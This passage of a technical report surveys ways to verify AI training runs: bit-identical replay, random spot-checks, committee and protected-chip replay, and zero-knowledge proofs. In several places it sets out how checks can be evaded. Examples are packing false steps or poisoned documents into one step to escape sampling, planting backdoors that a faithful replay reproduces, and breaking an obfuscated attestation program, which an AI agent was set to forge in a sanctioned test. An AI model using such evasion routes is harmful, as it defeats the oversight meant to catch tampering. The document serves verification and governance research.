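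Even an average of six numbers can differ in its last digit between machines, because an ordinary processor divides the sum by 6 while NVIDIA's software multiplies it by a stored value of one sixth. Donaghy and colleagues have every machine multiply by the same stored value when it averages gradients.

They also do most of the matrix multiplications with 8-bit integers and add the products as 32-bit integers. Adding integers involves no rounding, so the order of addition doesn't change the result.

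Donaghy and colleagues make the data independent of the cluster by defining it as one sequence of windows, each 4,097 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Three random number generators, all derived from the seed 42, choose which source supplies the next document, the order of the files within each source, and the order of the documents within each file. Once the sequence is set, the software sends each window to the GPU whose number is the remainder when the window's number is divided by the number of GPUs. Window 60 goes to GPU 12 in a cluster of 48 and to GPU 4 in a cluster of 8, but both clusters use it in the same training step.

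The last source of variation is the sum of the gradients from all the GPUs. Standard communication software chooses the order of this sum according to the layout of the cluster. Donaghy and colleagues used a fixed order instead. OPEN-1B was trained on six machines with eight GPUs each. Each machine adds its eight gradients in ascending order of GPU number, and the six totals, A to F, are combined as ((A + B) + (C + D)) + (E + F). A verifier has to use the same grouping, so the record of the run must include the layout of the cluster.

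### Replaying one step and covering the whole run

The run took 80,957 steps and 27.8 days of computing on 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Gensyn released the finished 1.61-billion-parameter model, the training data, the code and a checkpoint for every hundredth step. It also provides a hash of the batches, weights, optimizer state and gradients for every step. The software for checking a step, which Donaghy and colleagues call the audit harness, runs on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple computers and ordinary processors.

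To replay a step, the harness loads the state from which the step began and rebuilds the step's data. In the main part of the run, each step consists of 288 portions of four windows each, six for each of the cluster's 48 GPUs. The harness processes the portions one at a time, in GPU order. It calculates a gradient for each, adds the gradients in the same grouping as the cluster and applies the optimizer. If the hash of the result matches the published one, the step is correct. While adding gradients, the harness keeps at most two in memory and stores the waiting ones on disk, so one ordinary machine can do the work of 48 GPUs, though slowly.

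Donaghy and colleagues do not say how long this takes on a home computer. At the speed they measured for eight H100s, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes for a typical step. Most steps also require extra work, because the released checkpoints are 100 steps apart. A verifier checking step 12,345 must replay 45 steps from the checkpoint at step 12,300, unless someone else supplies the state in between.

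Nobody is likely to replay the whole run alone, since that would take one H100 about two and a half years. Donaghy and colleagues want many people to share the task. If each verifier certified one step, covering the run would take 80,957 verifiers. It would be more practical for each to replay the stretch between two checkpoints, which would require 810 verifiers, each using an H100 for about a day.

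Checking every training step gives much stronger evidence than checking a sample. Each certificate confirms that one published state leads to the next, so a complete set connects the initial weights to the finished model. Honest verifiers who replay every step will catch a single bad step that a random sample might miss.

The certificates must be accurate, but a careless verifier could approve a step without running it, and a malicious one could reject a good step. Gensyn's *Verde* describes a way to settle such disputes. The trainer and the verifier compare hashes to find the first step on which they disagree. If they halve the range each time, they need at most 17 comparisons for a run as long as OPEN-1B's. They then find the first operation within that step that gave them different results, and a referee recomputes only that operation. The procedure gives the right answer as long as at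 least one verifier is honest, but honest participants' machines must produce identical bits, or the referee would be judging differences in rounding.

Donaghy and colleagues report no steps certified by outsiders, so the collective audit is still a proposal, though its tools work. They tested repeatability on their own cluster in a run of seven segments. Each time they restarted from a checkpoint, they compared the hashes of the repeated steps with those from the previous segment. But Rhyner and colleagues observe that the paper reports no replay on a different number of devices, which the audit requires. Anyone who downloads the harness can now try such a replay.

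Verifiers also have to trust the software. Donaghy and colleagues call RepOps proprietary. If outsiders can't inspect its source code, they depend on the trainer's own library to check the trainer's results. A published specification of its arithmetic would let others write an independent version, and a conformance suite could test whether the two versions give the same bits.

### What repeatability costs

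OPEN-1B was slow to train for its size. Donaghy and colleagues found that training the same design with ordinary PyTorch was 6.8 times as fast on one machine with eight GPUs and 5.2 times as fast on six machines. The gap is narrower on six machines because the slow network between them takes up a larger share of training time with ordinary PyTorch.

These figures exclude hashing, which took about six seconds per step. With hashing, as in the released run, the ordinary version was about 6.7 times as fast on six machines. Donaghy and colleagues expect to eliminate most of the hashing time by hashing on the GPUs.

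The two versions also used different number formats, 8-bit for OPEN-1B and 16-bit for the ordinary version. When Donaghy and colleagues ran RepOps with 16-bit numbers too, it was 12.2 times slower than PyTorch on one machine. The 8-bit format reduced the slowdown but led to a worse model. By the end, its training error was about 0.2 higher than the ordinary version's, on a value of about 2.6.

A developer who spends $100 million on a training run is unlikely to accept a $500 million bill so that others can check it. Other methods cost much less, mostly because their guarantees are weaker. Two of the figures below appear in *Kernel Contracts* (2026), a proposal for specifying how GPU programs should behave, and *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026), a paper on training small models for medical data.

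| Method | Where the result repeats exactly | Reported cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core, NVIDIA's training library | same configuration | 2% more time | Rhyner and colleagues |
| PyTorch's deterministic mode | same hardware | 20–30% more time | *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* |
| Deterministic FlashAttention-3, backward pass only | same hardware | up to 37.9% less throughput | *Kernel Contracts* |
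| EasyScale | same type of GPU, varying number | under 1% more time | Rhyner and colleagues |
| EasyScale, image models | different types of GPU | 236% more time | Rhyner and colleagues |
| CertiSum, larger inputs | AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, varying number | 11.8–60.5% more time | Rhyner and colleagues |
| RepOps in OPEN-1B, without hashing | NVIDIA and Apple GPUs, ordinary processors | 420–580% more time | Donaghy and colleagues |

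The percentages are only roughly comparable, since the models, chips and baselines differ, but the overhead of determinism on one kind of hardware looks acceptable. The medical project avoided PyTorch's general deterministic mode by rewriting the one operation that caused trouble, which added an overhead of about 1 per cent. At a much larger scale, Yang and colleagues report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek made the training software for its V4 model deterministic from end to end.

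Developers have their own reasons to make training repeatable. When a run fails, engineers want to repeat the exact step that went wrong. In reinforcement learning, one program often generates the model's answers while another calculates how likely each answer was, and rounding differences between the two distort the training. A rule requiring determinism would therefore match what some developers already want.

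CertiSum suggests that repeatability across manufacturers could become practical too. It makes sure that most of its sums involve no rounding, so every order of addition gives the same answer and none has to be prescribed. The 4-bit format it uses has only 15 values, such as 0.5, 1.5 and 6, and each group of 32 numbers shares a scale that is a power of two. Every product of two such numbers is therefore a whole multiple of some small unit. If all the products in a sum, ignoring their signs, add up to less than 2²⁴ units (about 16.8 million), no partial sum needs more than 24 binary digits, and 32-bit arithmetic never has to round. The sum of 100,000,000, −100,000,000 and 1 fails this test because its terms, ignoring signs, add up to 200,000,001.

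CertiSum checks this condition with a few statistics collected while converting numbers to the 4-bit format. If it can't confirm the condition, it recalculates the result exactly by a slower method. In a test on web text, 24 digits were enough for 99.2 per cent of the matrix multiplication results. Some parts of training rarely pass the check, so CertiSum sends them straight to the slower method. Speed also depends on the data, with each step taking 16 to 22 per cent longer on source code than on web text.

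In the 200-step experiments, CertiSum gave identical weights and optimizer states on AMD and NVIDIA chips. They also stayed identical when Rhyner and colleagues changed the number of AMD chips and how work was divided between them during a run. Without CertiSum, the training error diverged at the first step after such a change. These tests used at most four chips, so they provide little evidence about the overhead in a cluster of thousands.

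Exact sums may suit the largest developers better than RepOps's fixed order. Trainers are moving to number formats with fewer bits to save money, and manufacturers round intermediate results in these formats differently. According to Rhyner and colleagues, Verde assumes rounding is the same everywhere, so a fixed order would not guarantee bit-for-bit identical results with these formats.

Alternatively, the trainer could keep its fast software and the verifier could imitate it. Yang and colleagues reverse-engineered how cuBLAS orders and rounds its sums. Their own version matched it bit for bit on three types of NVIDIA GPU, except where they had found a bug in cuBLAS. They also defined a short description of each matrix multiplication, listing every setting that affects the order of its sums. Two machines that follow the same description should get the same bits. A provenance record could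 include these descriptions, but so far they cover only matrix multiplication, and training involves many other operations.

### What a perfect replay leaves open

If volunteers replay all 80,957 steps of OPEN-1B and every hash matches, they will have shown that the published code and data produce the published weights. The data could still contain something harmful. It consists of 332 million documents, most of them web pages, and Donaghy and colleagues relied mainly on filters the original publishers had applied. If a few hundred of these documents plant a backdoor, every correct replay will reproduce it.

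In an audit, the verifier knows every document that went into the model but still has to find the troublesome ones and work out what effect they had. Donaghy and colleagues therefore seem too optimistic when they write that an audit makes it certain which biases a model may have.

A replay also reproduces mistakes in the code. During development, Donaghy and colleagues noticed that another quantity kept growing, and found that their 8-bit version of attention, the part of the model that relates words to one another, was producing gradients of zero where it should not. If they had missed the error, verifiers could have reproduced the faulty run perfectly. A replay would also reproduce a flaw that a trainer had added on purpose, so someone has to read the code as well as run it.

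The replay also does not cover runs that the trainer chose not to publish. The faulty version of OPEN-1B trained for more than 25,000 steps before its developers fixed the problem and restarted, and the released run includes none of that computation. A less open trainer could try a hundred seeds, keep the model whose behaviour suited it best, and publish a flawless record of that run alone.

Mismatches can be ambiguous too, because chips occasionally make errors without reporting them. *Kernel Contracts* cites research that found such errors in the training of language models. A single wrong bit changes the hash, just as adding a batch of pirated books to the training data would. The verifier can narrow the problem down to one operation, but may still have to decide whether a faulty chip or a dishonest trainer caused it.

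## Checking a run by replaying random steps

Replaying every step of OPEN-1B would take hundreds of volunteers, and the largest developers' runs are far bigger. It is less work to have the trainer commit to every step and then replay a random few. Whether this exposes a false claim depends on how many steps are false and whether the trainer can predict which steps will be replayed.

Spot-checking is older than modern AI. According to *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), researchers first used it to find out whether remote computers had skipped their tasks or made up the results. Projects that relied on volunteers' computers later mixed in tasks with known answers, which lowered the error rate with little overhead. Training is harder to check this way because nobody knows the right answer to a training step without computing it.

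### Proof-of-learning

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) applied the principle to disputes over stolen models. A thief may have the finished weights but not the intermediate states that led to them, so an owner who can produce those states has a strong claim to the model. The method is also meant for firms that divide training among machines they do not control and want to check each machine's work.

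The trainer saves a checkpoint of the model's weights at regular intervals. It also stores a list of the data used between checkpoints, hashes of that data, and the settings, such as the model's architecture and the optimizer. Training does not change. The weights take up most of the storage. At four bytes per weight, a thousand checkpoints of a billion-parameter model take up about four terabytes.

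The verifier starts with a statistical test of whether the initial weights look random, since a forger might otherwise begin from the stolen model. According to Jia and colleagues, weights fail this test after fewer than ten training steps. The verifier then loads a checkpoint, repeats the steps that lead to the next one, and measures the distance between the resulting weights and that saved checkpoint. Different chips round numbers differently, so the verifier accepts any distance below a threshold. The threshold has to be larger than the differences between honest replays, but much smaller than the distance between two complete runs of the same recipe.

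To save computation, the verifier replays only the largest updates in each pass through the data. Honest training tends to change the model in small steps, while a forger who attaches a stolen model to a genuine training history has to include a large change at some point.

Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a record takes at least as much work as training. They had no general proof, and later researchers forged records that passed verification with less work. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), several of whom had worked on the original scheme, concluded in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better understanding of how training behaves. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* still listed a robust version as future work in 2024, and Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took up the problem in *Towards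 Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*.

Forgers could exploit the scheme because a false result could fall within the tolerance for rounding and the rule for choosing which updates to replay was predictable. Fang and colleagues suggested that better models of rounding noise and stronger commitments might help.

### How Training Witnesses records a step

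Training Witnesses (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) deals with both weaknesses by replaying steps during the run, on the trainer's own machine. Software running alongside the training code records every step and occasionally repeats one. The core of this software, the attestation program, makes the random draws and signs the record. The verifier checks the record afterwards and needs no GPU.

The method runs the same compiled program twice on the same chips, so it doesn't need the special arithmetic that slowed OPEN-1B down. But it also loses the main benefit of that arithmetic, which is that an outsider can repeat the step on a different machine.

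The record opens with a random number valid for only one run, a hash of the starting weights and optimizer state, and a hash of the compiled program that runs a training step. The trainer can keep that program secret, but the software measures its size because a trainer could otherwise hide data in it and train on that data without listing it in any batch.

Recording billions of weights at every step would be slow and produce an enormous record, so the software records a sketch of them. It multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed matrix with far fewer columns, which reduces each row of weights to a few weighted sums. Suppose a row contains the weights 3, 6 and 3, and the multipliers are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. The sum is 2 + 4 + 1 = 7. A trainer who changes the first weight must also change at least one other weight to keep the sum at 7. In general, if the sketch keeps *l* sums per row, changing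 a row without changing any of its sums requires altering at least *l* + 1 weights. The software then hashes the sums.

The software hashes the optimizer state in several rounds, using new random multipliers in each. Two different states give the same result in any one round with a probability of at most one half, so the chance that they match in all 20 of 20 rounds is below one in a million.

An ordinary hash commits the trainer to the batch as a whole. To allow searches, the software also hashes every stretch of *L* consecutive tokens. Suppose *L* is 3, the text consists of tokens 4, 7, 2 and 5, and each stretch's hash is its tokens read as a decimal number. The hashes are then 472 and 725. To get from 472 to 725, the software drops the 4, multiplies by ten and adds the 5, which is much faster than hashing each stretch from scratch. The real hash uses a different base and keeps only the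 remainder after dividing by a large prime number.

Anyone who suspects a book is in the training data can hash its passages in the same way and look for them in the record. Changing one comma alters only the stretches that contain it, so the rest of the book still matches. The document tree that Meiklejohn and colleagues proposed would miss the altered copy. Both methods would miss a paraphrase or a passage shorter than *L* tokens.

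Each record in the chain contains the hash of the previous record and the public key for the next. The attestation program signs the record, uses its private key to derive a new one, then discards the old key. If someone later alters the record of step 40, its hash no longer matches the one in record 41, and the key needed to sign a replacement is gone.

After the software has recorded the state before and after a step, the attestation program hashes those entries together with its own secret, which in effect produces a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.01, the software replays the step. The trainer therefore has to commit to the step's result before finding out whether anyone will check it.

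To replay a step, the software restores the earlier weights and optimizer state and runs the compiled program on the declared batch. It then compares the whole optimizer state, the sketch of the weights, and one randomly chosen weight with the recorded values. When the trainer saves a checkpoint, the software also records a hash of the complete weights and the values of a few randomly chosen weights.

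The verifier receives this record together with the starting state and the final weights, and confirms that:

- the first signing key comes from a known version of the attestation program;
- the final weights match a checkpoint in the record, both in their hash and in their sketch;
- the replays used the program for the training step that the trainer declared at the start;
- every signature is valid, and each step begins with the weights and optimizer state that the previous step produced;
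- the random draws follow the rule, and every replay they called for succeeded.

Liu and Sharma ran these checks on one core of an ordinary processor. The record grows with the length of the run and the size of the model, but the verifier can read it as a stream and so needs only a constant amount of memory.

The method does not verify how the starting weights were produced. Liu and Sharma want it to work for fine-tuning as well, so, unlike proof-of-learning, it does not require training to start from random weights. A trainer could therefore begin with a model that already contains a backdoor and still produce a flawless record. The verifier can inspect the starting weights but can learn little from them about the data used to train them.

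It is also unclear how closely two sketches have to agree. Two hashes match only if the data behind them is identical bit for bit, but in the tests Liu and Sharma treat a sketch as changed only if its numbers differ by more than about one part in 100,000. To save memory, the software recovers the old weights by subtracting the update from the new ones, and rounding can make the result slightly inexact. Anyone writing an independent version would need a published rule for handling such differences.

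### Costs and detection rates

Liu and Sharma tested the method on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, replaying 1 per cent of the steps. On a 2.02-billion-parameter model split across two H100 GPUs, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much GPU memory. By comparison, ordinary PyTorch trained OPEN-1B's design more than five times as fast as the reproducible version.

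Most of the extra time goes to copying the optimizer state out of the GPU and writing the record. The software does much of the copying while the GPUs are waiting for data from each other, so the overhead is lowest where communication is the bottleneck. The measurements used only two GPUs, so the overhead may be different on a cluster of thousands. They covered 100 million tokens of training, which is enough to time the steps but far less than a full run for a model of this size.

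To test detection, Liu and Sharma inserted undeclared text, removed declared text, or swapped one for the other. The software caught the tampering almost every time at the amounts earlier research had found sufficient for effective poisoning. They compared it with two other methods. A statistical test by Choi and colleagues, which checks for signs that the model has recently seen the declared data, could not reliably detect additions, because a model that also trained on undeclared text has still seen the declared text. The other method, by Madrigal-Cianci and Chordia, saves and replays complete states and was much slower.

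They also tried to fool the sketch. Starting from an honestly trained 100-million-parameter model, they searched for weights that would change its output on chosen malicious sequences without changing its ordinary output or the sketch. The sketch detected every attempt shown in their plots. In a separate test, some small changes to parts of the model went undetected, but these had almost no effect on its output.

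### How many false steps escape

The detection rates follow from a short formula. Suppose the software replays each step with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a replay always exposes a false step. One false step then escapes with probability 1 − *p*. Two escape with probability (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*), and *k* of them with probability

(1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* = 0.01, a single false step goes undetected 99 per cent of the time. The probability that 459 false steps all go undetected is 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or about 1 per cent. The table gives the probability that every false step goes undetected.

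| False steps | 1% replayed | 5% replayed | 10% replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 35% |
| 69 | 50% | 3% | 0.07% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% | 0.003% |
| 459 | 1% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The formula does not include the length of the run. In a run of 1,000 steps, 459 false steps are nearly half, but in a run as long as OPEN-1B's they are less than 0.6 per cent. Random replay is therefore well suited to catching a trainer who replaced a tenth of the data throughout a long run, or who skipped every other step to save money.

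A trainer who is caught cheating could also start again until a run passes. Liu and Sharma write that with *p* = 0.01 this would take 100 full training runs on average. That is true only if each run has about 459 false steps. Half of all attempts would pass with 69 false steps, and nearly all would pass with one.

Protection depends on a rule that allows only one registered attempt for each run's random number and counts abandoning the run as failure. Someone has to enforce the rule and decide how to treat accidental crashes, which are common in runs that last for weeks. The trainer must also be unable to register another attempt under a different name.

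### Packing the false steps together

In the data tests, Liu and Sharma spread the tampering evenly over the run. This makes detection easier because it puts a given amount of undeclared text into as many steps as possible.

Suppose a trainer wants to add 300 undeclared short documents. If each goes into a different step, there are 300 false steps, and the check misses all of them only 5 per cent of the time. But each step of OPEN-1B's training used 1,152 windows of text, so all 300 documents would fit into a single step, and the check would then miss them 99 per cent of the time.

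Liu and Sharma's soundness theorem does not rule this out. It limits the chance of a successful forgery to a factor raised to the power *k*, where *k* is the number of false steps. That factor is at least 1 − *p*, where *p* is the replay rate, so for one false step and a 1 per cent replay rate, the theorem guarantees no more than a 1 per cent chance of detection. The near-certain detection in the experiments applies to tampering spread over many steps, and does not extend to every way the trainer could arrange the same number of documents.

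Tests that spread the text evenly across steps cannot show whether a backdoor would take hold as reliably if the text were packed into one step, so a verifier worried about backdoors should not assume that it would fail.

For some kinds of cheating, the theorem's limit is much weaker. If the trainer edits the weights directly without changing the optimizer state or the sketch, only the comparison of one random weight can expose the edit. Suppose the sketch keeps 20 sums per row and the edit changes 21 of 2.02 billion weights. The random weight is one of those 21 about once in 96 million replays, and the software replays only one step in a hundred, so the theorem offers practically no protection. Undeclared data is easier to catch, because with common optimizers such as AdamW it also changes the optimizer state, which the replay compares in full. For direct edits, the evidence comes from the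 experiments, in which the changes that escaped the sketch hardly affected the model's output.

To catch a single false step 99 per cent of the time, the software would have to replay 99 per cent of the run, which amounts to training the model twice. A rule that also replays the largest updates, as in proof-of-learning, might catch some crowded steps, but it would have to supplement the random draw because a trainer can prepare for a predictable rule. If a single false step matters, somebody has to check every step, as Donaghy and colleagues want volunteers to do for OPEN-1B.

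### The public leaderboard

Liu and Sharma designed the method mainly for research. They point out that the ICLR conference alone received 60,000 submissions this year, and that reviewers cannot repeat expensive training runs to check whether a new method was better or just had more data. They therefore opened a leaderboard at dvbench.org for training runs that come with a record.

To submit a run, a researcher adds a few lines of code that wrap the model, the optimizer and the training step. During training, the software sends each new part of the record to the site, where a verifier checks it as it arrives. The site then signs and stores the result. Sending the record during the run also prevents the researcher from withholding it until the results are known.

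The site also compares the hashes of the training text with a central collection of known datasets, and shows which datasets it recognised and what percentage of the text they make up. It stores the hashes in a Bloom filter, a compact structure that occasionally reports a false match but never misses a real one. So if a search for a test question finds nothing, the recorded batches did not contain that question in the same words. Researchers who release their weights but not their data can still let others run this search.

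Researchers can record the questions their model received and the answers it gave, but the leaderboard does not verify how they turned those answers into a score. A faulty or generous marking script would go unnoticed. Liu and Sharma left scoring unverified so that the site could accept any kind of evaluation, including tasks in which a model acts in a simulated environment.

The site also lists runs without a verified record, for which readers have to trust the trainer as usual. Liu and Sharma invite submissions but do not say how many runs the leaderboard contains, so it is hard to tell whether anyone else uses it.

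The leaderboard also does not measure how well the check works. To measure this, its operators would need to submit doctored runs of their own, including some with all the tampering in one step.

### Trusting a program on the trainer's machine

The verifier relies on the attestation program's signature as evidence that the software replayed step 40 and found a match. The verifier never sees any step being replayed, so a trainer who could sign in the program's name could invent both the steps and the replays.

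Ordinary software cannot keep a key secret from the owner of the machine it runs on. Liu and Sharma therefore run the attestation program inside an obfuscated virtual machine, a layer of software that makes the program's instructions hard to follow. They also use white-box cryptography, which works the key into the calculations so that it is hard to extract. They assume that the trainer cannot imitate this program, copy the relevant code out of it, or modify it without invalidating the record. They call this an engineering assumption and do not prove it.

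Liu and Sharma's soundness theorem assumes that a secure cryptographic method, such as a zero-knowledge proof of the program's execution, ties the attestation program to the rest of the software. To gain speed, they replaced that method with the disguised program. The figure of 1.19 times the training time is for this faster version, which the theorem does not cover. Its soundness depends on how well the program is disguised.

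Another weakness is that the training code might alter parts of the recording software, because they run in the same Python process. Before each call, the recording software checks that its own functions are unchanged, and it refuses certain operations that could interfere with them. Liu and Sharma call this protection best-effort.

They gave the packaged software to an AI agent, Kimi K3, rather than commissioning a professional security audit, and asked it to produce a valid record for a model trained on undeclared data. It had not succeeded after eight hours. This shows that the disguise is not trivial to break, but a developer with a lot to hide could put a team of specialists on the problem for months.

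The assumption may be good enough for a research leaderboard, since few academics would spend months reverse-engineering a program to rank higher. It is a weak basis for a treaty or a safety law, because one successful break would let the trainer produce any number of false records that look genuine.

An obfuscated program also fits awkwardly into an open standard. Outsiders cannot easily read it to check that it does what its developers claim, and nobody can write a compatible version without a signing key that verifiers accept. Whoever holds the main key and decides which versions count as genuine, currently its developers, becomes the root of trust for every record.

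### Using a committee or a protected chip

*OVIG* (June 2026) has a committee do the replay instead. The protocol is for customers who pay another firm to fine-tune a model. Before the random draw, the firm records its commitments on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite. The committee members then replay the selected parts on their own machines.

These machines round differently, so the committee needs a tolerance, which was one of the weak points of proof-of-learning. *OVIG* sets the tolerance by running the declared procedure honestly on different GPUs before the job starts and measuring how far the gradients diverge. The committee later compares gradients instead of weights, because some optimizers shrink the effect of tampering before it reaches the weights. It also looks at how the differences are distributed, because if a trainer changes a hundred gradient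 values out of a million, the average difference hardly moves but the largest differences stand out.

In tests on language and image models, the check caught every attempt to skip part of a batch, reuse old gradients, calculate with lower precision or tamper with the data. It also withstood an attacker who knew the tolerance and tried to steer the model while staying within it. Proof-of-learning and two other methods each failed against that attacker in at least one setting. Honest training failed the check less than 0.5 per cent of the time under fixed settings, and at most 1.1 per cent when the committee reused a tolerance for other data or chips.

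The reported computing overhead is 14.3 per cent, not counting the initial measurements. The trainer saves the state only every 2,000 steps, which cut storage for one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models by a factor of 1,996 compared with saving every step. But long intervals make false steps easier to miss when they are close together. Suppose a run has 100,000 steps, divided into 50 intervals, and the committee replays five intervals chosen at random. If every interval contains one false step, the committee will always find some. If all 50 false steps are in one interval, it will miss them 90 per cent of the time. If it instead replayed a tenth of the steps, drawn individually, it would miss all 50 only 0.5 per cent of the time.

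*OVIG* partly makes up for this by having the firm pay a deposit, which it loses if a replay fails. If cheating is worth $100 to the firm and the chance of detection is 10 per cent, a deposit of more than $900 makes cheating unprofitable on average. This can deter a company that wants to save on computing. A deposit does little against a government that wants a backdoor in a rival's model, since nobody knows how large it would have to be.

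The customer also has to trust that most committee members are honest, and the protocol does not specify how to choose them. It does not cover attacks on the optimizer state or tampering too slight to show up in the gradients. Its advantage over Training Witnesses is that several parties outside the trainer's control repeat the work. These parties need suitable hardware and access to the data, and *OVIG* does not keep the data private in a dispute.

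AFTUNE, a system by Jin and colleagues, replays parts of a training run in a protected processor. It is meant for customers who pay to fine-tune a proprietary model whose weights they may not see. The provider trains on its normal machines and gives the customer hashes of the intermediate states. Later the customer picks random blocks of the run, for example four of the model's layers over three training steps, and the processor recomputes only those. The blocks are small because the processor's protected memory cannot hold a large model. The customer learns whether the results match within a tolerance, and the weights never leave the processor. The customer must trust the chip's manufacturer, though the chip is again in the hands of the provider it is supposed to check.

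## Checking a run that the developer keeps secret

A committee that replays training steps needs the trainer's data and weights, and even the verifier of a Training Witnesses record receives the finished model. The companies that train the most capable models usually refuse to share their data or weights. They regard their data and methods as trade secrets, and anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the company's safeguards. A shared protocol for these companies therefore has to check claims about training without showing the verifier the data or weights.

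### What a zero-knowledge proof of training proves

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. For one training step, the statement could be that the trainer knows weights, an optimizer state and a batch that match three published hashes, and that the declared step turns them into weights that match a fourth hash. The verifier receives the four hashes and the proof, but not the weights, optimizer state or batch.

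Software first translates the step into a long list of equations, and the trainer then proves that its secret numbers satisfy all of them. A random test can let the verifier catch a wrong result with much less work than repeating the step would take. Suppose the trainer multiplies a matrix A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by a matrix B, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and claims that the product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier picks two random numbers, say 1 and 2, and multiplies B by them, which gives (17, 23). Multiplying A by that gives (63, 143). Multiplying C by the two random numbers also gives (63, 143), as it must if C is correct. If the trainer had changed the 50 to 51, the last number would have been 145 instead of 143.

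This test, known as Freivalds' algorithm, needs about 5,000 times fewer multiplications than repeating the calculation for matrices with 16,384 rows and columns. Proof systems combine such shortcuts with commitments and random masking, which keep the matrices hidden.

The shortcut only works with exact arithmetic. In floating point, the two sides of the comparison add their numbers in different orders, so rounding can make an honest trainer fail the check. Most proof systems therefore convert the model to whole numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime. The proof then covers the converted model's calculation instead of the one the GPUs did.

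Such a proof shows that the model was trained on the committed data, which the document tree of Meiklejohn and colleagues could not do. Together, the two methods would let a trainer show that a particular file was not used in a secret run.

### How large a run existing systems can prove

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) compares the systems built so far. One of them, zkDL, proves the training of convolutional networks with tens of millions of parameters, a type of network often used for images. VeriLoRA handles language models with up to 13 billion parameters, but only for fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Proving one step takes about 250 seconds on an A100, an older NVIDIA GPU. At that speed, 1,000 steps would take almost three days.

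Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues published a proof of training for deep neural networks in 2024. *zkLLMPoT*, which cites their work, followed in October 2026 with a proof designed for large language models. Its developers plan to release the code after the review period, so outsiders cannot yet repeat their measurements.

*ZKPROV* (2025) avoids most of the computation by not proving the training steps. It uses signatures and commitments to tie a model's answer to an authorised dataset, and keeps both the dataset and the weights secret. This is enough for someone who mainly wants to know which authorised dataset an answer is tied to, but it does not show whether the trainer followed the declared procedure.

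This work is still far from the scale of a frontier training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs at about 500,000 times the cost of training, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. At that rate, proving a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion.

### A blueprint for frontier training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that this figure results from how earlier systems work and is not a fundamental limit. In their blueprint, training stays on the GPUs, the trainer commits to intermediate results, and only a random sample of the calculations is proved.

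Before the run, the trainer writes a machine-readable description of one training step, including the model's layers, the optimizer, the number formats, the order of additions and the seed for shuffling the data. The trainer publishes a single hash of this description, the dataset and the initial weights, but keeps the description secret. The verifier then picks random items from the dataset, and the trainer runs one full step on them and proves that the result follows from the description.

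During the run, the GPUs hash six intermediate results per layer at every step, and the trainer publishes the hashes as a chain. For a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the GPUs hash about 35 gigabytes per step. The trainer also stores the weights from the last 100 steps, which take up 81 terabytes, so that it can repeat recent calculations. To repeat older ones, it has to keep the weights from every step or replay the run from saved checkpoints.

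These hashes all come from the trainer, who could invent a consistent run while the GPUs work on something else. The verifier therefore installs a network tap, a device that records the traffic between machines. Machines that train a model together have to exchange data such as gradients at every step. The tap hashes this data as it passes, and the trainer's figures must later match those hashes. Because the tap reads secret data, the trainer needs to be sure that only hashes leave it. Baker and colleagues suggest using devices that both sides have vetted. As a stopgap, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would accept network cards that attest to the software they run. These cards are easier to install but give weaker protection against a well-resourced cheat.

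The verifier chooses a secret random seed before training and publishes a commitment to it. Once the trainer can no longer change the chain of hashes, the verifier reveals the seed, which determines the steps, layers and individual numbers to check. The trainer repeats the selected calculations on its own GPUs. It then feeds the results into a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs a public checking program on secret inputs and proves that the program ran correctly.

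Suppose one machine multiplies the inputs 2 and 1 by the weights 3 and −1, adds the products and sends the result, 5, to a second machine. The checking program confirms that the inputs, weights and result match the committed hashes, that 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) is 5, and that a 5 appears in the right place in the traffic the tap recorded. The verifier learns only that the check succeeded.

With real weights, the program also has to reproduce the GPU's rounding. It splits each floating-point number into its sign, exponent and digits, and enforces the rounding rules with about 90 equations between whole numbers for each multiplication and addition. The proof therefore covers the arithmetic the hardware performed. Freivalds' shortcut no longer works, so the program instead recomputes 4,605 randomly chosen entries of each matrix product. The proof is only about 200 kilobytes.

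The trainer can also commit in advance to rules for the run, such as a limit on the share of documents that a public classifier flags, or a ban on reinforcement learning. Each proof then includes a check that the run still complies.

As in Training Witnesses, small changes can escape the sample. A sample of 4,605 entries from a matrix will almost certainly include a wrong one if 1 per cent are wrong, but if only one entry in 33.5 million is wrong, the sample will include it about once in 7,300 attempts. The choice of steps matters even more. For a run of 100,000 steps, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest 10,610 challenges, only ten of which cover a whole step. A single false step would be challenged only about a tenth of the time, and usually on just one operation.

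If a trainer adds undeclared data equal to a tenth of the declared dataset, 49 random checks of the training inputs will expose it 99 per cent of the time. If it adds one undeclared document for every 100,000 declared ones, a 99 per cent chance of detection takes about 460,000 checks, so a few hundred poisoned documents could still go undetected.

### Measurements and estimates

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured only one slowdown in complete training steps, the one caused by making the training deterministic. Most of their other figures are projections for a model more than 50 times larger.

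| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from determinism, 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s | 1.6–8.2% | measured |
| Slowdown from hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | estimated for optimised software |
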